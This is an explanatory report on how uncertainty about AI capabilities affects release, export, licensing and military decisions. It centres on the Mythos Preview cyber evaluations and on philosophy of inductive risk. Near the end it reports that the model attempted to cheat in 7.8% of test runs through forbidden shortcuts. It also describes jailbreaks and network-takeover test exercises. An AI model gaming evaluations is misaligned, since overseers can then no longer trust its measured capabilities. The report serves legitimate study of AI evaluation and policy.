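# How uncertainty about AI capabilities shapes policy and security decisions

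## What is being decided, and what is not known

Governments, companies and armed forces regularly make decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) systems before anyone can say with confidence what those systems can do or will soon be able to do. These decisions include who may use a system, whether it may be exported, whether soldiers may rely on it, and how much public money to spend on building such systems or defending against them. In April 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting about Mythos Preview, a new model from the AI company Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Almost nobody outside Anthropic had tested the model, and a commentator in the Yale Journal on Regulation attributes the company's decision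 not to release it to the public to internal tests.

Waiting for better evidence would also have been a decision, since it would have left the banks exposed if the warning was right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis written with guidance from over 100 experts, calls this the evidence dilemma. Policymakers can act early on weak evidence, or wait for strong evidence that may come too late.

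### Four unknowns

Asking how dangerous a model is combines four questions: what a present model can do, what its users will do with it, what the next models will do, and what a rival or a secret programme already has. Bessent and Powell wanted the banks to prepare for Mythos and for similar models that might follow from any source, which involves all four questions. Evidence on one question often does little to answer the others.

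It can be hard to establish a present model's capability, meaning what it can do when someone uses it well, as distinct from what it usually does or what its maker allows. This looks like the easiest question to answer because someone can run the model and see. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Associated Press, 2026) reports two claims about Anthropic's Mythos models. At a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". The same month, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the government that the models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good". These claims could both be true, because Warner was describing what the model did to one set of systems, while the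 experts and executives were comparing it with other tools. Warner's account was also second-hand. He attributed it to the head of the National Security Agency, which declined to comment. The article's headline describes finding vulnerabilities, which is a weaker achievement than breaking in.

Any test result also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools and computing power. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the same freelance projects with two different sets of tools. It completed 1.7% of them acceptably using a text command line and 0.8% using a computer's graphical interface. That is roughly four projects against two, so the gap may be partly luck. A success shows that a model can do a task, but a model that fails might still succeed with different prompts or tools.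 This is one reason Bengio and colleagues consider it difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform a given dangerous task. In 2025 several companies added protections to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Even if everyone agreed on what Mythos can do, we would still not know how people would use it. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, quotes a speech of 1 May 2026 in which Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, observed that a firm can use the model to find and fix its own weaknesses and that an attacker can use it to find and exploit them. Whether the model helps defenders or attackers more depends partly on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with the other means already available. The letter's phrase "not uniquely good"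 is a claim about uplift, and uplift is easy to misjudge. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which software developers believed that AI was making them more productive, while it slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex coding tasks. The tools have improved a great deal since, but self-assessments of uplift are probably still unreliable.

Use also depends on safeguards, the measures that stop users from reaching a capability the model has. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that these two models, released in June 2026, share one base model. Fable 5 has conservative restrictions and went on general release, while Mythos 5 lacks those restrictions in areas such as cybersecurity and went only to a small group of partners. Their underlying ability is much the same, so most of the difference for a would-be attacker comes from the safeguards.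 A jailbreak is a way of getting past safeguards. Universal jailbreaks work broadly and narrow ones work only in particular cases, so a report that "someone jailbroke the model" may describe anything from a nuisance to the loss of all the model's safeguards.

Then there are the models that do not exist yet. A legislature that drafts a law to take effect in two years is writing for them, and no test can help it. Bengio and colleagues found little expert consensus on whether progress up to 2030 would plateau, continue at its recent rate or accelerate sharply, for instance because AI systems speed up AI research itself. Two terms in this part of the debate cause confusion:

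- A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The set keeps changing, and a rule for "frontier models" will cover different systems each year unless its drafters fix the meaning some other way.
- AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, but its definition is disputed. Bengio and colleagues require "all or almost all" cognitive tasks. Mazeika and colleagues cite work that takes well-educated individuals as the yardstick. Two forecasters could agree about every future model and still put AGI years apart.

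Outsiders mostly cannot test what capabilities a rival already has. A letter to Bessent dated 3 June, posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), cites a prediction that other organisations would introduce models with capabilities similar to those of Mythos within 18 months. That prediction concerns public launches, so it leaves open whether a laboratory or intelligence service already had such a model and kept it secret. The problem also exists within a single country. Bengio and colleagues note that the public and policymakers know especially little about systems that AI companies use internally and have not released.

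### The decisions, and which of them can be undone

At least six kinds of decision depend on these unknowns: release, export control, licensing, military use, public spending and treaties. How much a mistake matters depends a lot on whether anyone can reverse the decision.

For release, the main question is where the model runs. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can switch it off. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers to comply with a US government directive to keep foreign nationals from using them. *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order* (Crosman, 2026) reported that the government was responding to a jailbreak risk that Anthropic considered minimal. By 1 July the company was restoring Fable 5 with extra safeguards, including a fallback to another model, Opus 4.8, for requests that trigger its security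 controls, according to *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger* (Crosman, 2026). The withdrawal was therefore reversible, but customers who depended on the product went nearly three weeks without it.

Switching off access did not fully undo the release. Users still know about any flaws they found while they had access. Other developers can also train a model on a stronger model's outputs, a technique known as distillation, and Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who did this with as few as 1,000 examples. If a model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters, the developer cannot recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards more easily.

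Holding a model back is easier to reverse than releasing it. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic initially deemed Mythos too dangerous to release, then put a model of the same class on general release on 9 June 2026, two months after announcing Mythos. In the meantime, the restriction disadvantaged people who wanted the model for defence. The Federal Reserve, whose chair had helped to warn the banks, went at least three months without access to Mythos Preview while it sought to check its own systems, according to *The Fed Sought Early Access To Anthropic's Mythos To Address Its Capabilities* (International Business Times, 2026).

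Export controls, which restrict what may go to foreign countries or foreign nationals, are quick to impose and quick to lift on paper, but their side effects may last longer. A foreign customer who loses a product overnight has a reason to look for another supplier, and a foreign government has a reason to fund one. The signatories of the June letter argued that the directive could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them, partly because it took good tools away from defenders. That depends on what the adversaries already had, so an argument about export control can depend on the unknown that is hardest of the four to check from outside.

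Licensing, under which a developer needs permission before it releases a model, is slow in both directions. Bengio and colleagues point out that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Repeal takes legislative time as well, and by then agencies and companies have built their routines around the rule. A voluntary scheme is much easier to drop. President Trump signed an executive order in early June 2026 that set up a framework for federal vetting of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, with participation left to the developer. A later order could undo it quickly, and on its stated terms the cost to a developer that takes part is a delay of a month or less per model. (What a voluntary scheme costs when a developer that matters declines to take part is another question.)

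Military use of AI involves both buying systems and acting on their advice. Procurement decisions can be reversed, if messily, but an attack that a commander orders on a model's bad advice cannot. CryptoSlate's *Fed, Treasury warn banks* reports that the Treasury, the State Department and the health department moved to stop using Anthropic's products on 2 March 2026, and that the General Services Administration ended the company's government-wide contract a week later. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Yet by June, the Associated Press reported, Anthropic and US agencies were cooperating on tests for vulnerabilities. An agency that changes course like this loses time and has to move staff between tools.

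A government can cancel a spending programme, but it cannot recover the money that contractors have already used. How much value remains depends on what the money bought. Repairs to a hospital's computer network keep most of their value whether the next models turn out strong or weak, but a data centre sized for one forecast of AI progress might lose much of its value if the forecast is wrong. A state that leaves a treaty is freed from its own obligations but loses its partners' restraint. Bengio and colleagues write that international coordination reduces national sovereignty, leaves less room to experiment with different rules, and requires long negotiations between countries whose priorities diverge. A treaty that limits capabilities also requires each party to judge what the others are doing where it cannot observe them.

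### How fast capabilities moved

The pace of change makes all of this harder, because a judgement about capability can be out of date before the decision based on it takes effect. Mazeika and colleagues built the Remote Labor Index, the test behind the GPT-5 figures above, from 240 projects that human professionals had completed in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each AI agent got the same brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether its work was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects, or about six. But when evaluators compared the agents' work head to head, newer models generally did better than older ones, even on projects that none of them completed. The tests were run about half a year before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview,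 so the 2.5% is a starting point and doesn't show what the models in dispute in 2026 can do.

Progress is easier to see in programming and mathematics. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. The length of the tasks that agents complete with 80% success had been doubling roughly every seven months. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score that no AI system had reached before.

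Expert summaries also go out of date quickly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues listed things that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not do, including solving mathematics and science problems that require novel insight. The list summarised research published before December 2025. An official who read it in April, when the bank chiefs met, was reading about models at least four months old and could not have told from it whether newer models could already do any of the things listed. Bengio and colleagues describe such reviews, including their own, as static snapshots of a rapidly moving field.

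On the Remote Labor Index, the six agents' scores ranged from 0.8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 2.5% for Manus. That is a threefold difference between leading systems, but it came to only about four projects. The index also leaves out a lot of ordinary work, including projects that require talking to a client, working in a team or doing anything physical, and work whose results take time to show. Mazeika and colleagues warn that an AI with a perfect score might still do worse than people at the work they excluded. The index doesn't measure hacking or weapons work, which most of the security decisions above are about, so a rise in scores is evidence of broad improvement but only indirect evidence of any particular danger.

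Mazeika and colleagues also had to set a pass mark. They first tried detailed scoring checklists, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. They instead asked three evaluators whether a reasonable client would accept the work, and took the majority view. The evaluators agreed with each other about 94% of the time, which is high, but the pass rate still depends on a decision about what counts as good enough, and for whom.

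## Why a technical judgement about capability contains a policy judgement

The pass mark in the Remote Labor Index is a small example of a general problem. When a laboratory reports that a model cannot help a novice build a biological weapon, somebody has decided that evidence short of proof was good enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that such decisions always rest partly on values. Evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Factory inspectors, for example, should be very sure before they accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but they can accept a batch of belt buckles on much weaker evidence.

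Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Rudner argued that this risk brings values into science itself, because accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of the work. He thought the older arguments, which pointed to scientists' choice of problems and their biases, were weak because a defender of neutral science can answer that the choice comes before the science starts and that bias is a fault to remove. Accepting a hypothesis requires a decision about how much risk of error to tolerate. The usual 5% significance level, for example, means tolerating one false alarm in every twenty tests of an effect that isn't there, and statistical theory doesn't determine that number. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether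 anyone had asked them that question.

In 2025, some companies added protections to their models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. They treated that uncertainty as a reason to act because the possible harm was serious, whereas uncertainty about how well a model plays chess would not lead a company to hold it back.

### Jeffrey's reply

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepted most of this argument but drew the opposite conclusion. Suppose that tests on a batch of polio vaccine make it very probable that the batch contains no active virus. That probability might be high enough for a vet inoculating a pet monkey but too low for a doctor inoculating a child. A scientist who declares the batch either safe or unsafe therefore overrules one of them. Applying the strictest standard to everything doesn't help,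 because that standard is too strict for the monkey. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and let each user decide according to what that user stands to lose.

A division of labour in which testers supply a number and officials make the value judgements is appealing for AI, because a bank supervisor, a hospital and an export-control office may all need to act on the same test of the same model.

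### A rule for restricting a model

Jeffrey's users would choose the action with the best expected outcome, which gives a simple rule for deciding whether to release a model. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, L the loss from releasing a dangerous model, and C the loss from restricting a harmless one. Assume for now that the two correct decisions cause no loss.

- Releasing the model costs p × L on average.
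- Restricting it costs (1 − p) × C on average.

Restricting is the better choice when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p > C / (C + L).

The threshold for restricting depends only on the ratio of L to C. An official who thinks a wrongful release would be 99 times as bad as a needless restriction (C = 1, L = 99) should restrict whenever p exceeds 1%, while one who thinks it would be four times as bad should restrict only when p exceeds 20%.

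Both thresholds rise if restriction works less well than this calculation assumes. If it prevents only half the harm, perhaps because another developer soon releases a similar model, they become about 2% and 33%. Restriction can also do harm when the model is dangerous, because defenders go without the tool too, as the Federal Reserve did while it sought access to Mythos Preview. If restriction prevents all the harm but C applies whether or not the model is dangerous, the threshold becomes C / L, which raises the second official's threshold from 20% to 25% and barely changes the first's.

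Suppose that 10% of models like this one are dangerous, and that a test catches 70% of dangerous models and clears 95% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous, and the test flags 70 and misses 30. It clears 855 of the 900 harmless models and wrongly flags the other 45. So 885 models get a clean result, and 30 of those, about 3.4%, are dangerous.

| Evidence | Chance that the model is dangerous | Official with a 1% threshold | Official with a 20% threshold |
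|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 10% | Restrict | Release |
| Clean result | 3.4% | Restrict | Release |
| Model flagged | 61% | Restrict | Restrict |

The two officials accept the same test, starting estimate and arithmetic, but they still disagree after a clean result. The break-even point is 855 divided by 30, or 28.5. Anyone who thinks a wrongful release is more than 28.5 times as bad as a needless restriction should restrict the model despite the clean result, and otherwise should release it.

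The first official restricts the model whatever the test shows, so the test is no use to her. It catches 70% of dangerous models, and it would have to catch about 92% for a clean result to change her mind. She will probably complain that the test isn't good enough, and her colleague will find it adequate. Their dispute will sound technical, even though they disagree about the stakes.

The decision also depends on the starting estimate. If only 2% of such models were dangerous, a clean result would lower the chance that this one is dangerous to about 0.6%, and both officials would release it. Nobody has 1,000 comparable models to count, so the 10% starting estimate is itself somebody's judgement.

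### If waiting brings better evidence

An official can also hold the model for further testing. Suppose first that this testing would settle the question completely. The official would then make the right decision, so the only loss from waiting would be the delay itself. After a clean first result, the cautious official's best immediate choice is to restrict, with an average loss of 0.97C, so she should wait if the delay would cause a smaller loss than that. Her colleague's best immediate choice is to release, with an average loss of about 0.14C, so he should wait only if the loss from delay is below that figure. A month's delay might well meet both conditions.

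Real evidence is less decisive. A second clean result from an independent test of the same quality would lower the chance that the model is dangerous to 1.1%, still just above the cautious official's threshold, and a third would lower it to about 0.35%. But tests that use similar prompts and tools tend to miss the same models, so repeating them would lower the chance by less than this. Waiting also helps less if a rival is about to release an equivalent model. And some of the most useful evidence, such as what attackers do with a model, arrives only after release, when nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model.

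### Where the probability comes from

All of this takes the probability p as given. Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's proposal and objected that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either. He conceded that this was one of the most serious difficulties for his view and that such difficulties might defeat it, but he thought they could not save Rudner's.

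Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, got further than the abstract argument by looking at what scientists do before they have any probability to report. Her main case is a 1978 study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, by toxicologists at Dow Chemical. Regulators relied on it heavily. The toxicologists dosed rats for two years and then examined their livers for tumours. Pathologists evaluated the same slides from the female rats three times, in 1978, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and reached different tumour counts. In 1990 the seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify some of the slides, so they took a majority vote.

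A pathologist who treats every borderline slide as harmless will make dioxin look safer than it may be, while treating every one as cancerous will make it look more dangerous than it may be. The usual remedy is not to tell the pathologists which dose each rat received. That could not fully work here because the higher doses had left other visible damage in the liver, which could reveal that a rat had received a high dose. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 evaluation.

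Douglas found the same problem at two other stages. When researchers choose a significance level, they trade false alarms against missed effects. They can reduce both only by running a better experiment, and a two-year cancer study with 200 rats cost roughly $3 million. They also have to interpret the result. The rats on the lowest dose showed no significant increase in tumours, which might mean low doses are safe. But with 50 rats per dose, the study could not have detected an effect in one rat out of a hundred. Countries that assumed a safe dose existed set limits about 100 times higher than countries that did not, such as the United States.

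AI testers make similar choices. They decide how many attempts a model gets, how much computing power to use, whether a half-successful attack counts, and when to stop trying to draw out better performance. In the worked example, somebody had to estimate that the test catches 70% of dangerous models. If the testers stopped too early and the true figure is 50%, a clean result leaves a 5.5% chance of danger instead of 3.4%. An official who receives only the final number cannot correct for this.

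So Jeffrey's reply only partly works. He was right that a tester should not declare a model safe on behalf of everyone who might use it. Testers can also show more of their choices, for example by reporting results for several computing budgets and pass marks. But somebody still has to choose the budgets, and an official with two days to decide will probably look for one number. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, similarly concludes that critics were right to fault Rudner's original argument, but that science advisers must still make value judgements for practical reasons, including the form in which they have to communicate their results.

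Douglas argues that values can affect how much evidence a scientist demands but can never count as evidence themselves. The profit a company would make from releasing a model, for example, is no reason to believe that the model is safe. She also sees little or no need to weigh the social consequences of a mistake when the chance of error is negligible or nothing outside the laboratory depends on the result.

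### When nobody can supply a probability

Under deep uncertainty, the parties cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes. The rule may still help if they can agree on a range. If everyone puts p somewhere between 0.5% and 15%, the official with the 20% threshold can release the model without a more precise estimate, but the official with the 1% threshold cannot decide, because the range includes values on both sides of 1%.

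Jeffrey considered the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax criterion as an alternative for cases where no probability can be justified. Under this criterion, an official chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of release is L and that of restriction is C, so the official will restrict whenever L is larger than C, and no test result short of certainty will change that. Jeffrey objected that this treats nature as a malevolent opponent, which he found no more reasonable than assuming that everything will turn out for the best. He accepted that maximum caution is sometimes right, but he had no account of when. Planners have since developed other methods for finding choices that work reasonably well across many forecasts.

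The rule has two further limits. It adds L and C together as though the same person bore both, but a needless restriction may hurt a software company, while a wrongful release may hurt a hospital's patients. It also leaves out outcomes that nobody has thought of.

### Questions that science can pose but not answer

Philosophers of inductive risk mostly ask what a scientist should do with incomplete evidence. Alvin Weinberg, a nuclear physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was more interested in questions for which the evidence may never come. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), he coined the term "trans-science" for questions of fact that people can state in scientific language but that science cannot answer. One of his examples was whether a radiation dose of 150 millirems, close to the yearly limit at the time, raises the mutation rate in mice by half a percent, as a straight-line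 extrapolation from high doses would predict. Testing this directly at the 95% confidence level would take about 8 billion mice. Another example was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers can multiply the failure rates of the parts, but they can't prove that they have thought of every way a reactor could fail, and it isn't practical to run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years to check.

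The obstacle in those examples is cost. Weinberg also included questions about how a particular person will behave, such as what Khrushchev would do in the Cuban missile crisis, because individuals vary too much to predict reliably. Questions in a third group, such as which branch of science deserves more money, are about what is valuable and have no factual answer.

Testers who see no harmful output in 2,000 independent attempts with an AI model still cannot exclude, at the 95% confidence level, a true rate of one in a thousand. At that rate, a popular model would produce harmful output repeatedly, because it handles far more than a thousand requests. Deciding whether to release the model also requires predicting whether a particular group will try to misuse it, which depends on the individuals involved, and judging how much harm would justify withholding a useful product, which is a question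 of value.

Harvey Brooks, in a 1972 letter also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, asked Weinberg to separate questions that science can never answer from those it cannot answer yet. Better tests may eventually answer many questions about what a model can do. But models improve from month to month, so the answers may arrive after the model has been replaced, which would make the questions unanswerable in practice for the official who had to decide about it.

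Weinberg thought scientists had a duty to make clear where science ends but were bad at it. In the dispute over low-level radiation, neither side would admit that the question could not be resolved. He favoured formal hearings with cross-examination for trans-scientific questions, partly because they force experts to admit what they do not know. He also gave the American public's access to the debate some of the credit for American reactors having more safety systems than Soviet ones, which had no containment shells until shortly before he wrote.

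Funtowicz and Ravetz (1993), in *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, thought Weinberg's problems differed from ordinary applied science only in scale or feasibility. They were interested in cases where "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". Their scheme has two dimensions, uncertainty and decision stakes:

- When both are low, standard methods are enough, and researchers can use a conventional significance level without thinking about it. This is applied science.
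- When either is moderate, the work calls for professional judgement of the kind a surgeon or a senior engineer exercises, including judgement about the cost of errors.
- When either is high, they call the work post-normal science, in contrast to the routine puzzle-solving that the historian Thomas Kuhn had called normal science.

Their main addition is the stakes dimension. A technically simple result can still be post-normal if enough depends on it. The test in the worked example would be routine for a model that sorts photographs, but not for one that might break into banks. They also don't treat delay as neutral. They write that waiting for all the facts before preparing for rising seas "would be another form of imprudence".

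Their remedy is an extended peer community, in which people with a stake in the decision help to check the quality of the evidence. They point to Lyme disease, where local residents spotted the pattern of symptoms before the experts did. They answer the objection that such people are self-interested and lack theory by saying that experts also have biases and often lack practical knowledge. This approach seems right for pollution, where residents can see and smell the problem. It's harder to apply to an AI model that a company has shown to a few dozen partners, because outsiders can't use the model to check the evidence.

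### Who draws the line, and who has doubts

Weinberg assumed that an honest expert could find the border between science and what lies outside it. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, studied how scientists draw that border in public and what they gain by it. This boundary-work, as he called it, can win them authority and jobs, keep both from rivals, and protect research from political interference.

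His first case is John Tyndall, a physicist who campaigned for science in Victorian Britain. Tyndall had two rivals to deal with, the Church, which claimed authority over nature, and the engineers, whose steam engines and telegraphs seemed to owe little to science. He credited science with whichever qualities set it apart from the rival in question. When clergymen attributed the Prince of Wales's recovery from typhoid to national prayer, Tyndall backed a proposal to pray for a chosen hospital and compare its death rates before and after. (Nobody ran the experiment.)

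Gieryn's account is a reason to ask who benefits when someone calls an AI question purely technical. A company that says so is claiming the decision for its own engineers, and a minister who calls the same question political is claiming it for the government. Either may be right, but calling the question technical or political is not evidence of who should decide it.

Jasanoff (2004), in *States of Knowledge*, goes further and questions whether anyone can cleanly separate technical judgements from policy judgements. She uses the term co-production for the idea that the ways in which people know the world are "inseparable from the ways in which we choose to live in it". In one chapter, Clark Miller describes how scientists stopped treating climate as a collection of local weather problems and began treating it as a single global system. That change gave people a reason to build global institutions,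 which in turn needed global knowledge. "Frontier model" may be a similar case. People use the phrase partly to pick out a group of systems to make rules for, and once the rules exist, companies and agencies have a reason to measure whatever the rules mention. Co-production therefore helps to explain why people test one claim rather than another, while inductive risk concerns how much evidence the claim needs.

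Sociologists have also studied who believes the resulting figures. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) describes his work on the accuracy of nuclear missiles, which suggested that doubt was lowest among people who were committed to the missiles and received the accuracy figures second-hand. He called this dip in uncertainty the certainty trough. The people who produced the figures knew how much judgement had gone into them and had more doubts. Opponents of the missiles were also more doubtful, including those who preferred bombers, such as Senator Barry Goldwater, who made the missiles' reliability an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign. This pattern differs from the natural expectation that the people closest to a technology trust it most and that outsiders fear it out of ignorance.

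If AI follows the same pattern, an official who asks the department that bought a system will get a more confident answer than one who asks the engineers who tested it. This is a conjecture, because MacKenzie presented the curve as a schematic summary of several pieces of research, and AI developers might be more confident than missile engineers were.

### How far politics reaches into the facts

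Critics often complain that such accounts make facts look more political than they are. This argument was fiercest in the "science wars" of the 1990s, between scientific realists and social critics of science. *Donald MacKenzie's Inventing Accuracy and the Science Wars* (Chaudhury, 2019) places MacKenzie's book on missile guidance in the middle of that dispute. MacKenzie had himself asked whether anyone who digs deep enough will reach "a solid foundation of technical fact" (quoted in *Reading Response*, Loukissas, 2006).

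Douglas's own case supports the objectors. The pathologists disagreed about the number of tumours, but on every evaluation the rats on the two higher doses had significantly more than the untreated rats, and those on the lowest dose did not. Judgement affected the borderline slides but not the main finding. Co-production faces a different difficulty, because it is hard to think of a result that would count against it. Jasanoff answers that co-production is a way of interpreting events, not a theory that makes predictions. She also denies that science is merely a by-product of political interests. That protects her from the charge of reducing facts to politics, but it also means that an official cannot use co-production to decide which side of a dispute is right.

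Weinberg would probably have sided with the objectors on part of this. He quoted the journalist Robert Bartley, who had asked, "If all questions are political, why not leave them all to the politicians?" He also wrote that everyone would agree that a catastrophe follows if all the safety rods in a boiling-water reactor fail just as the turbine trips, with no further countermeasures. Public debate cannot change that outcome. The trans-scientific question was whether all the rods could ever fail together.

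The objection is strongest where someone has demonstrated a capability. If Mythos broke into a classified system, that is true regardless of what anyone thinks of Anthropic or the government. Claims that a model cannot do something, or is no better than the alternatives, leave much more room for judgement. The security experts who called the Mythos models "not uniquely good" had to decide which other tools to compare them with and how much skill to assume in the person using them. Two careful officials with different fears could reasonably choose differently.

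## How test results become claims about danger

A claim that a model is dangerous often starts with a test, but nobody can read the danger straight off the score. Getting from one to the other takes six steps:

1. Testers choose a set of tasks.
2. They decide how much effort to put into elicitation, including how large a computing budget the model gets.
3. They decide what counts as success and turn the attempts into a score.
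4. Someone infers how the model would do under real conditions.
5. Someone infers how much harm would follow.
6. A company, an agency or a newspaper puts the conclusion into a public statement.

Mythos Preview illustrates these steps well. Its developer, a government institute and an outside research group all published evidence about it, and officials were already acting before most of that evidence came out.

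### Anthropic's announcement

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working way of using it. Anthropic gave access for defensive work to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It did not plan a general release. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the programme, called Project Glasswing, and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In October it moved the members into a broader scheme with three tiers of access for security professionals.

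The main evidence was that Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explained in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that this figure was an estimate based on 198 of the model's reports, which contractors had reviewed by hand. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. If the remaining findings held up equally well, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. The method is sensible, but Anthropic also said it sent the most severe bugs to human reviewers, so the 198 may not have been typical.

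Outsiders could check very little of this at the time. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings, which would let anyone confirm later that the company had those findings in April. Until then, readers could not use the fingerprints to judge whether the findings were serious.

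### Choosing the tasks

Anthropic's researchers searched for new flaws partly because the older tests had become too easy. When a model solves nearly every task in a benchmark, its score can't show the limits of its ability or distinguish it from another model that does equally well. The model also can't have memorised previously unknown flaws during training. But other people can't easily rerun the search to compare models. Carlini and colleagues reported one direct comparison, on flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already patched. The earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

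The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own test results later in April, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Some of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

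Each of these exercises tests a narrow skill, whereas a real attack involves dozens of connected steps, so AISI also used "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

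Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the computers that control industrial equipment. AISI pointed out that the model got stuck in the parts that involve ordinary IT. The test therefore hardly measured its skill at attacking industrial systems, and the failure doesn't show that it lacks that skill.

### Why a score is a lower bound

A model may fail a test only because it lacked the right tools or enough time. For AI agents, time mostly means computing budget, which testers measure in tokens, the small chunks of text a model reads and writes. A larger budget lets the model make several separate attempts, or work longer on one, checking its work and recovering from mistakes.

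AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, shows how much the token budget can affect a test result. No model that AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have reported that no model could finish it, and the report would have been accurate for that budget. AISI also estimated that, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that would take a skilled person roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens per task, the estimate rose to roughly 14 hours.

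The effect varies by task and model. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a small budget can hide progress between generations. On a healthcare benchmark, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. METR (2026), a research non-profit that tests AI models, similarly says that a plain score is fine if scores barely change with spending, but that the measure has to take spending into account if they keep rising.

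AISI stopped its network runs of Mythos Preview at 100 million tokens, while performance was still improving, so "3 out of 10" describes the model with that budget. At the prices Anthropic set for Glasswing participants, 100 million tokens cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on the split between input and output. Many criminal groups could probably afford that, and an intelligence service could afford far more. The right budget for a test therefore depends on which attacker the official is worried about.

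Test results also depend on which version of the model is tested. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research organisation's review of the public evidence, distinguishes an early internal version from the stronger one that Glasswing participants received on 7 April. AISI's first results apparently came from the early version, so they understated the capabilities of the model that participants were already using.

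A test score is a lower bound on a model's capability only if the successes are genuine. Models sometimes take forbidden shortcuts, such as searching the internet for a solution. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that AISI staff review transcripts by hand to keep such shortcuts from inflating its published results. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview attempted to cheat in 7.8% of test runs.

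### What the score leaves out

Ten attempts are too few to measure a model's success rate precisely. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65% (a 95% confidence interval). The rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If two versions both had a true success rate of 45%, their results over ten attempts each would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. Further evidence that the newer version was better is that it completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

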